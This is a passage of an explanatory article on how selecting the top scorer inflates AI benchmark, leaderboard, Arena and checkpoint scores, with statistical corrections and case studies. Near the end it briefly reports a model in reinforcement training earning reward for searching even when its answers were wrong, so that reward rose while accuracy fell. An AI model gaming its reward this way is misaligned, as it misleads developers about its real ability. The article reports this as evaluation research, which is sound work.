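The formulas assume that each score would approach the correct value if the test were long enough, which isn't true of a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Suppose ten models are equally good at a buyer's work, but the benchmark's peculiarities raise or lower each model's score by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top score will be at least 1.5 points too high on average, however many tasks the benchmark has. Shrinkage won't correct this, because the estimated spread in ability includes the spread from these peculiarities. If abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, then with unlimited tasks h² comes out as 1, although on average only half of any lead reflects a difference in ability.

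*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large the overstatement can be when an organization builds a statistical model from past data, chooses the action the model rates best, and uses the same model to estimate the benefit. In one example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to a point just below the maximum, then falls to zero. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose and the benefit there is 100, the line is typically off by only about 6. But the line predicts the largest benefit, 99.5, at the maximum dose, where the real benefit is zero. Fitting the line again on separate data doesn't correct the mistake, because it gives the same line.

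Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, using data designed so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used the models both to place 1,000 more and to estimate the improvement. The estimated gains were around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in two published studies of real refugees. The researchers conclude that this way of evaluating assignment methods would show a gain whether or not the methods work, not that the published methods fail. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from this kind of optimization, 53 evaluated them with a model, and 35 used the same model that had made the decisions.

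A benchmark score is a simpler quantity, an average of observed results, so the comparison with AI models is an analogy. But a benchmark also stands in for the work a buyer cares about, and choosing the top scorer favors models whose scores most overstate how well they do that work.

### Shrinkage, fresh data and inference on winners

A ranker can correct the winning score by shrinking it, by testing the winner on new tasks, or by calculating an interval that allows for the selection. Shrinkage needs no new tests, but it depends on a good estimate of s and cannot remove luck that all the candidates share. Hu and Tang compared shrinkage with testing on new tasks in 151 runs in which models had improved their instructions over many rounds by reusing the same 16 tasks, which inflates scores further. The true gain averaged 6.2 points, and the score on those 16 tasks overstated it by an average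 of 10.8. Shrinkage cut the average overstatement to 0.7 points, but the typical error of a single estimate only fell from 15.5 points to 10.7. Testing the original and final instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, which is still almost as large as the average gain.

Of these remedies, only fresh tasks can also correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, provided they come from the buyer's own work.

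When no new tasks are available, an evaluator can split the existing ones, choose the winner on one half and score it on the other. The choice is then less reliable because it uses fewer tasks. If two models' true scores are one percentage point apart and their results differ on 20% of tasks, choosing on 250 tasks instead of 500 lowers the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 64%. Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. In simulated experiments with two options, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's performance when the options were similar, while the raw score was best when they were far apart. In the same simulations, choosing by the raw scores from all the data worked best whenever the options really differed.

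Some users need a range, for instance to promise a minimum level of performance. The ordinary 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is valid for a candidate picked in advance but not for a winner, as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains. With ten equally good candidates and independent errors, it contains the winner's true score 78% of the time, and with a hundred candidates only 8% of the time. Coverage falls less when errors are correlated, to about 89% for ten candidates at ρ = 0.7.

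Statisticians call correcting this overstatement "inference on winners". Older methods widen the winner's confidence interval enough to cover whichever candidate might win. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, object that some of these methods widen it by the same amount however clear the win is. They propose a method whose interval approaches the ordinary one when the rivals are far behind.

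A stricter method gives an interval that contains a candidate's true value in 95% of the repetitions in which that candidate wins. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that someone who picked drug A because it won, and wants to know how good it is, needs this conditional guarantee, not just one that holds on average over all possible winners.

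The conditional guarantee requires a much wider interval when the race is close. Suppose two models have independent errors with a standard error of 1 point and the winner scores 80%. If the other scored 78%, the conditional interval starts at 77.6%, not far below the 78.0% of the ordinary interval. If the other scored 79.8%, the conditional interval starts at about 61.5%. The data can hardly rule out a much weaker model after such a narrow win, because a weaker model that got lucky would have produced nearly the same scores.

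A hybrid method by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues limits the width of the intervals, but according to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), it no longer guarantees coverage for the particular winner. Bakshi and colleagues instead add a little randomness to the choice, usually picking the top scorer and occasionally a close rival, with known probabilities. The user sets how much quality to give up. In their example, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. The drawback is that the method sometimes passes over the top scorer, which Zrnic and Fithian prefer to avoid.

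Correcting the winner's score can also make a decision harder. Berman and colleagues describe a firm with a well-tuned product that will switch to a new one only if it is confident that the new one is better. Removing the bias makes the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that the firm can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile. A slightly optimistic estimate may be more useful to such a firm than an unbiased one that is too noisy to act on, as long as the firm does not also use the optimistic estimate as its forecast.

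## Reading a public leaderboard with rank intervals and tiers

A rank interval gives the range of places an entry could plausibly hold, such as 3rd to 15th, and a tier groups entries that the data cannot put in order. These are useful even when the winning score has been corrected, because that correction doesn't show whether the order of the entries below it is reliable. Printing a standard error beside each score helps only partly, because the reader still has to compare every entry with every other, whereas a rank interval already includes those comparisons. Statisticians build rank intervals mainly by ranking the entries again on new sets of tasks drawn from the old ones, or by testing every pair of entries.

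### Resampling the tasks

Xu and colleagues' method, RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), starts from a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry. It draws rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then ranks the entries on this new set of tasks. Repeating the process 5,000 times shows how often each entry came first, second, third and so on. Dropping the best 10% and the worst 10% of an entry's places leaves its 80% rank interval. Because the method always draws whole rows, a hard task counts against all the entries at once, as it does on the real leaderboard.

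For a benchmark of 500 tasks, each draw contains only 268. If two equally good entries finished four tasks apart by luck, redraws of all 500 tasks would tend to keep the lucky one ahead. Smaller draws are noisier, so near-equal entries swap places more often. The drawback is that the rank intervals reflect the noise of a 268-task benchmark, about 1.4 times the noise of the real one.

Xu and colleagues also use these draws to correct the scores. The winner of a draw has usually been lucky in it, so it scores higher there than on the full benchmark. They average this excess over all the draws and multiply it by √(268/500), because luck affects scores less when there are more tasks. The result estimates how much of the real first-place score is due to luck. They repeat the calculation for every lower place.

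On 100 simulated leaderboards modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the raw winning score was 1.41 points too high on average and the corrected one 0.21 points too high. Using full-size draws left an error of 0.46 points. Shrinkage fitted to all 173 entries left 1.10 points, probably because the entries range from very weak to very strong, which makes almost any gap look genuine. Even the best correction reduced the typical error of a single winning score only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because it removes the average overstatement but not the rest of the noise.

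### Testing every pair

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* describes a method that compares entries in pairs and counts how many rivals are significantly better and how many are significantly worse than each entry. In a field of ten, an entry with two significantly better rivals and five significantly worse ones must rank between 3rd and 5th.

Running many tests produces some false alarms, so the method applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence the more rivals remain. Suppose the method allows a 5% error rate for the whole interval and has already separated the leader of a 500-task benchmark from all but 20 rivals. It then counts the next rival as worse only if the leader is ahead by about three standard errors. That lead is a little over four percentage points if the two entries disagree on 10% of the tasks. An 80% interval from resampling separates entries on much weaker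 evidence.

The two methods also estimate different things. RULER estimates where an entry would rank if someone drew a new set of tasks, while the pairwise method finds the true places that are consistent with the data. Suppose twenty models are equally good and better than all the others. Because they are tied, every place from 1 to 20 counts as a true place for each of them, and a pairwise interval will usually contain all twenty places. RULER would give each model about a 5% chance of each place, so its 80% interval would run from roughly 2nd to 18th.

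In simulations with tied models, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* found that intervals from a bootstrap, a resampling method, contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for pairwise intervals. Without ties, both methods contained them at least 98% of the time. The simulations predate RULER, which draws smaller samples to handle ties, so the 66% may not apply to it.

A pairwise interval also depends on what the test counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, used results for 15 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 100 ways of phrasing the prompt. They took 100 questions from each subject, so each model had 570,000 answers across all the prompts. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models separated clearly, even those in the middle with almost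 the same accuracy. When they instead averaged each model's answers within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the overall scores stayed the same, but the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth.

The first test shows whether the models differ on these particular questions, and the second shows whether they would differ on new subjects, which is what most people who consult a leaderboard want to know. Phrasing mattered much less than subject. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the phrasings as the observations, the intervals were narrow again, even with only 57 phrasings. Subjects also differed in how well they separated the models. The clinical knowledge questions divided them into several groups, while almost all of them were equivalent on virology.

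With hundreds of thousands of answers, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest setting an indifference margin before looking at the scores. With a margin of two points, the test checks whether one model beats another by more than two points, and models closer than that share their places.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also predicts a model's place on a task that nobody has tried yet. The method first calculates an interval for the model's place on each existing task. On TabArena, which compares 44 models on 51 datasets of tabular data, this gives each model 51 intervals, each with a best and a worst place. The prediction runs from the 13th-best of the best places to the 13th-worst of the worst places. At these settings, the method guarantees only that this range will contain the model's true place on a new dataset at least 45% of the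 time. A stronger guarantee would need wider intervals. The prediction also assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, which may not hold for a buyer with unusual work.

### The top of SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 27, 2026, with 173 entries and 500 tasks. These were its first seven entries:

| Place | Scaffold and model | Score | Adjusted score | 80% rank interval |
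|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |
| 5–7 | EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–16 |

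The excess in the first-place score, estimated from the draws, is 1.12 points. Because two entries are tied for first, each score is lowered by the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.90 points. The tied entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry came first in 26.4%. After the correction, the third entry is only a tenth of a point behind.

An entry here is usually a model together with its scaffold, so these chances describe combinations. Both leaders use Claude 4.5 Opus, so someone choosing only a model can add their chances together, which gives that model at least a 59.5% chance of holding first place. The models were therefore less evenly matched than the entries. But Claude 4.5 Opus scored 2.4 points lower with a third scaffold, so part of its lead may come from the scaffolds.

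To form tiers, RULER goes down the list and keeps adding entries as long as all their intervals share at least one place. The first tier has 13 entries, whose intervals all contain 6th place. Entries in different tiers can still have overlapping intervals. For example, an entry whose interval began at 7th would fall into the second tier, even though the interval of the third entry, in the first tier, also includes 7th.

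The size of the first tier depends on the level of the interval, with 13 entries at 80%, 15 at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. It also depends on how the computer draws the tasks. When Xu and colleagues let all tasks from the same software project vary together, the tier shrank to four entries, while the estimated excess stayed almost the same (1.16 points). One would expect grouping to make the order less certain. Part of the drop may have occurred because the grouped calculation used the noise of 500 tasks and the standard one used the larger noise of 268. The benchmark has only 12 projects, too few for grouping to give a dependable result, and Xu and colleagues treat the grouped calculation as a stress test.

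The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point excess estimated for the current leaders. This comparison is rough, because the excess depends on how many close rivals an entry has, and the field was different each time. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two entries differ, gives a firmer result. A rise of 0.8 points is four tasks out of 500. Even if the new entry solved everything the old one solved plus four more tasks, a fair coin would produce a split that uneven 12.5% of the time, so a four-task lead can't pass the test at the 5% level. The smallest lead that can pass is six tasks, or 1.2 points, and only if the new entry solved everything the old one solved.

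### Fourteen benchmarks and a held-out check

Xu and colleagues applied the same procedure to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. Ten of the 14 are:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in first tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
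| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.53 | 3 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.12 | 1 |
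| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest corrections. But a small correction does not guarantee a clear winner. On WildBench the top score is hardly inflated, yet two models share the first tier.

Only two of the 14 have a single leader. The leader of the pooled LiveBench questions came first in 99% of the draws and stayed alone in its tier even at the 95% level. In LiveBench's separate categories, the first tier holds 2 models in coding, 4 in language and 19 in following instructions. The lead on Tau2's telecom tasks is weaker than it looks, because the tasks cover only three types of problem. The leader came first in 94.3% of the draws, but letting the tasks of each type vary together cut that share to 75.5% and raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

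To check the corrections on tasks not used for the ranking, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark at random into two halves, ranked the entries on one half, and scored the winner on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on the whole, so both figures are larger than they would be for the published leaderboards.

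The improvement was uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, the average excess for the winner fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but the correction for second place was too large and turned an excess of 0.66 into a shortfall of 0.72. On LiveBench's instruction tasks, 3.2 points of the 7.8-point excess remained. The corrections make top scores more accurate across many leaderboards, but a reader cannot assume that any single adjusted score is accurate to within a point.

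### Leaderboards built on votes

Some leaderboards have no test that an answer can pass or fail. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, sees the answers of two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting each model's wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference:

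chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The ratings are the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. They use the chess rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes and a 17-point lead means winning 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Arena had let some companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten.

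Publishing only the best of many noisy ratings inflates the published rating, just as choosing the top scorer on a benchmark inflates its score. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect with versions whose ratings averaged 1200, but they report two different figures for its size. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 versions in their account of the simulation.

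They also ran two live experiments in March 2025. In the first, they submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

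The identical copies show how much ratings can differ by luck. Each had a margin of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so chance could easily produce the 17-point gap between them. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

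LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of ratings in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the gain. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that any company could test as many versions as LMArena had room for, under a policy it published in March 2024.

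Luck alone could plausibly produce the 11 points. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the formula for equally good candidates gives an excess of about 14 points for the best of 50. The simulated gain of 50 points from 20 versions would need ratings with a standard deviation of about 27, far more than voting luck produces, so most of that gain must come from real differences between the versions. A company that tries 20 versions and releases the best would have a model that voters prefer, and new votes would confirm its rating. A rival with equally good versions that could submit only one would usually rank lower. The complaint about unequal access therefore holds even if LMArena is right about the noise.

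Voters' preferences can also differ from quality. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% Arena examples. It won 49.9% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, while a model trained without Arena data won 23.5%. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so it does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The experiment does show that a company with more Arena data can tune its models to the kind of prompts Arena's users write. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

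Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets a company test several versions of a model before release and see the results privately. The company can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public one. A rating needs at least 1,000 votes. If a model collected its votes before its release, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The version a company chooses may have scored well partly by luck, and new votes remove that advantage, so a reader should give little weight to a preliminary rating. Arena does not publish the scores of the versions a company discarded, which would show how many it tried.

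### Judges that differ in reliability

AlpacaEval and WildBench use AI models as judges instead of human voters. Xu and colleagues resample the tasks but keep the judges' published verdicts, so their intervals do not include the variation that would come from using a different judge or running the same judge again.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add the judge's reliability to the Bradley–Terry model:

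chance that judge k prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k (s_A − s_B)))

Here s is a model's quality and γ_k is how sharply judge k responds to differences in quality. If A is one unit better than B, a judge with γ of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, while a judge with γ of 0.2 prefers A 55% of the time. The method estimates both s and γ_k from the verdicts alone, so nobody has to know the right answers.

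The ordinary model treats every judge as equally reliable. In simulations with judges of varying reliability, its 95% intervals covered the true quality scores less than 95% of the time. Coverage got worse as the number of verdicts grew, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. The new model's intervals were narrower, and their coverage stayed near 95%.

When every judge sees every pair equally often, this matters more for the size of the gaps than for the order, because the better model still wins more of the votes and, with enough of them, ranks higher. The order may be wrong when different judges compare different models. The new model also cannot correct a mistake that the judges share, because a judge gets a high γ by agreeing with the ranking that the verdicts jointly imply. If most judges favored long answers, the one that favored them most consistently would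 get the most weight.

### Running the same test twice

Most SWE-bench results come from a single run, and a second run would give a different score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The spread was no smaller at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. Two runs usually diverge within the first few percent of their text and may then follow different strategies.

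One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks with one scaffold. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run at that score has a standard error of 2.1 points when the choice of tasks is also counted, so variation between runs accounts for about half of the variance.

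Xu and colleagues treat the published answers as fixed and state that variation between runs needs to be assessed separately, though their method does capture part of it. Random variation that affects each task independently adds to the spread of results across tasks, which resampling measures. Resampling misses anything that raises or lowers the score of a whole run, such as a slow server, and it cannot detect that someone ran the test several times and submitted the best result. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would on average be about 2.3 points above the typical one. That is about two and a half times the correction RULER makes at the top of SWE-bench Verified.

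Other measurements of coding agents also show that results change between reruns. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature zero. For a second model, 12.7% changed. In the earlier example, two equally good models had different results on about 10% of tasks. Two runs of one model can therefore differ as often as two close rivals do, and a test that uses only the tasks with different results will include many where the difference is unrelated to ability.

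The instability is often confined to part of a benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall index, on a scale of 0 to 100, still had a standard deviation of only 0.94, because the changes mostly canceled out. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares the best of four attempts with their average for 76 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The gap reached 19.4 points for one combination on a set of SWE-bench tasks.

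Averaging several runs shrinks this noise, but slowly. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per task, and a one-point improvement about 36. Adding runs does not reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line tasks, requires at least five public attempts at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows a margin beside each score. GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 87.4% ± 1.8, and Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code scored 83.8% ± 2.3. With a different scaffold, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%.

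Those margins look too small to be 95% intervals that account for the choice of tasks. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and five attempts at each make 445. Even if all 445 were independent, a score of 87.4% would have a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% interval of about 3.1 points either way. Results from attempts at the same task are correlated, so the true interval is wider. The printed margin is probably either a standard error or a measure of variation between runs. A reader who took it for a 95% interval would trust the ranking too much.

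Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that affects all of them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can move scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources, and scores were 6 points higher with the largest allowance than with the smallest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the model. Beyond that, they let agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

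Two companies that test equally good models on different machines can therefore get different scores, and resampling the tasks would not show why. A larger allowance can be reasonable, because some users will run their agents on powerful machines. But the score then describes the model with that allowance, and comparing it with a score from a tighter setup favors the company that used the larger one.

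Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's approach to set the limits for version 4.0. The developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Agents now run out of time or crash less often than in version 3.0. The new version also repairs some tasks and drops others that no longer separated the models because they had become too easy, so an unchanged model's score can differ between versions.

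## Choosing a checkpoint or a variant inside a lab

Laboratories usually score each checkpoint of a training run on a validation set, a limited collection of tasks reserved for choosing among them, and keep the checkpoint with the highest score. Luck raises that score, as it does the top score on a leaderboard.

Picking its top candidate costs a lab little beyond the tests. Any overconfidence shows in how the lab later uses the winning score, for example if it publishes the score as a measure of the model's ability or treats it as proof that a new training method works.

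Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes being misled by small evaluations when comparing checkpoints of a model trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The first comparison used about 36 questions from each of several question sets. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on one set and 41.7% on another, but only 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each. Some neighboring checkpoints also swapped ranks. The drops of 11 and 7 points are about 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors of a 36-question score, roughly what one would expect from picking the highest-scoring of a handful of equally good checkpoints.

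Verma now uses 36 questions only for a rough impression and 500 for choosing a checkpoint, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points on a single score. If two checkpoints answer the same 500 questions and disagree on 10% of them, the margin on the gap between their scores is about 2.8 points, but neighboring checkpoints often differ by less than that. A second evaluation of the same model, with 500 questions per set, averaged 23.1%, compared with 30.8% in the first. Verma lists possible causes, such as a different description of the search tool or a different rule for checking answers, but has not found out which was responsible.

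### What a larger validation set buys

Chang, Zhang and Wu measured the value of validation data in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters by training them further on example questions with answers, mostly mathematics problems, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. Across 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points.

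Much of that gap could be noise. If ten checkpoints were equally good and any two of them disagreed on 10% of a 500-question test, their highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 3.1 points on average. On the larger of the study's two mathematics tests, which has 1,319 questions, the difference would be 1.9 points. The worst checkpoints may also come from early in training, when nobody would consider keeping them.

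The researchers compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint. Choosing by generated answers means keeping the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. Choosing by validation loss means keeping the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers, which takes less compute because the model does not have to generate text. Choosing by agreement means keeping the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints of a run, which requires no answer key.

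They then tested each chosen checkpoint on separate questions. The table shows the results for 60 mathematics runs, in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets. The full validation set had 305 to 313 examples.

| Rule | Gain from 32 examples to the full set | Lead over choosing by loss | Lead over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
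| Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to +0.14) | | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

More validation data helped, and choosing by generated answers clearly beat choosing by loss. But neither of the two better rules reliably beat keeping the last checkpoint, which takes no testing, and choosing by loss did worse than keeping it. A laboratory that switched from loss to generated answers would see a real improvement and might conclude that it could now find the best checkpoint, when it had only stopped picking bad ones. With just 32 examples, choosing by generated answers scored 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, although that difference could be chance.

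Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, following a plan they had fixed before training began. Choosing a checkpoint by its generated answers gave results 0.87 points better with 1,024 validation questions than with 32. This method was 1.05 points better than choosing by loss, but only 0.09 points better than taking the last checkpoint (−0.06 to +0.22).

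An interval that includes zero still allows for some benefit from choosing, but the results suggest that in these settings the average gain over the last checkpoint is at most a few tenths of a point. In the mathematics runs, choosing by generated answers beat the last checkpoint in nine of the 19 combinations of model, data and training method and lost to it in the other ten. The runs were short, with at most 756 training steps, and used little training data. Choosing could help more in a longer or less stable run, where the last checkpoint might be worse.

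### Scoring on the questions used to choose

On the full test set, the best checkpoint of a run was 0.97 points better than the last on average. This figure overstates what anyone could gain by choosing, because the same questions picked the winner and scored it. To measure how much the score rises for this reason, Chang and colleagues used a matched-half test:

1. Split the test questions at random into two halves of equal size.
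2. Find the checkpoint with the highest score on one half.
3. Calculate its lead over the last checkpoint on that half, and then on the other half.
4. Swap the halves, and repeat the whole process for 200 random splits.

The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the last checkpoint on the questions used to choose it, but only 0.05 points higher on the others. The difference of 1.29 points (1.01 to 1.59) is the part of the apparent gain that comes from reusing the questions. Both comparisons use the same checkpoint and the same number of questions, so neither a change of model nor a larger test can explain the difference.

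Choosing by agreement produced a smaller difference, 0.31 points. It never uses the right answers, but it still adapts to the test questions, because the most common answers to them decide which checkpoint is chosen. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a test set is untouched just because nobody looked at the answer key.

### Choosing from the training log

Testing every checkpoint takes computing time and requires suitable tasks with known answers. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a checkpoint without a validation set when training uses reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts each question several times and earns a reward for good answers. The training software already records the rewards and the probability the model gave to each answer.

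The method takes the questions from the last 100 steps before a checkpoint, keeps the 3% to 10% on which the model was least certain, and uses the average reward on those as the checkpoint's score. The idea is that success on hard questions predicts performance elsewhere better than success on easy ones. The method takes almost no extra compute, but the score rests on few questions. Each step used eight, so only 24 to 80 of the 800 questions are kept.

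The researchers trained three models, each with a billion parameters or fewer, on three sets of problems and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks, giving 12 comparisons for each training set. Their method did best, or tied for best, in 6 of the 12 comparisons on the first training set, 9 on the second and 5 on the third. Choosing by a validation set did best in 4 on the first and none on the second. Choosing the last checkpoint did best in 2, 2 and 3.

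These results suggest that the last checkpoint is a weaker default after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin. Each result averages three training runs, and the largest gains, 2.5 to 5 points, came on a benchmark of 50 problems, so they amount to one or two more problems solved per run. Nguyen and colleagues also used MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks, to choose the share of hard questions, which gave their method an advantage on that benchmark.

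Training rewards can also rise while accuracy falls. This happened for 1,302 steps in one of Verma's runs, because the model could earn reward for behavior such as searching even when its answer was wrong. Scoring checkpoints by logged rewards could therefore favor the later, worse ones, whereas a validation set that checks only the answers would have shown the drop in accuracy.

### Keeping every change that scores better

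Developers also use scores to improve the instructions a model receives or the software around it. In a keep-if-better loop, a program proposes changes, scores them on a set of tasks and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. It then starts again from the new version, usually with the same tasks.

Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions in such loops. In the main study, whose design they fixed in advance, each loop ran for 20 rounds. They then tested the surviving instructions on 600 tasks that the loop had never used. Each entry in the table is an average over eight loops, in percentage points.

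| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 tasks | Final score too high by, 16 tasks | Held-out gain, 256 tasks | Final score too high by, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, sorting questions | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, sorting questions | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, bank messages | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, grade-school math | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

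With 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. On bank messages, the score on those tasks rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Reusing the same tasks makes the problem worse each round, because a rewrite that happens to suit them becomes the starting point for the next. The excess that built up during the loop averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 tasks, it was only 1.7 points in the last ten rounds.

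The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the model and task, improved on the version they would have replaced. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 tasks reported gains of 12.5 points on sorting questions and 14.1 on bank messages, but the held-out changes were −2.2 and 0.0. A lab with a mature product is in the same situation, where few changes help but the score will still show progress.

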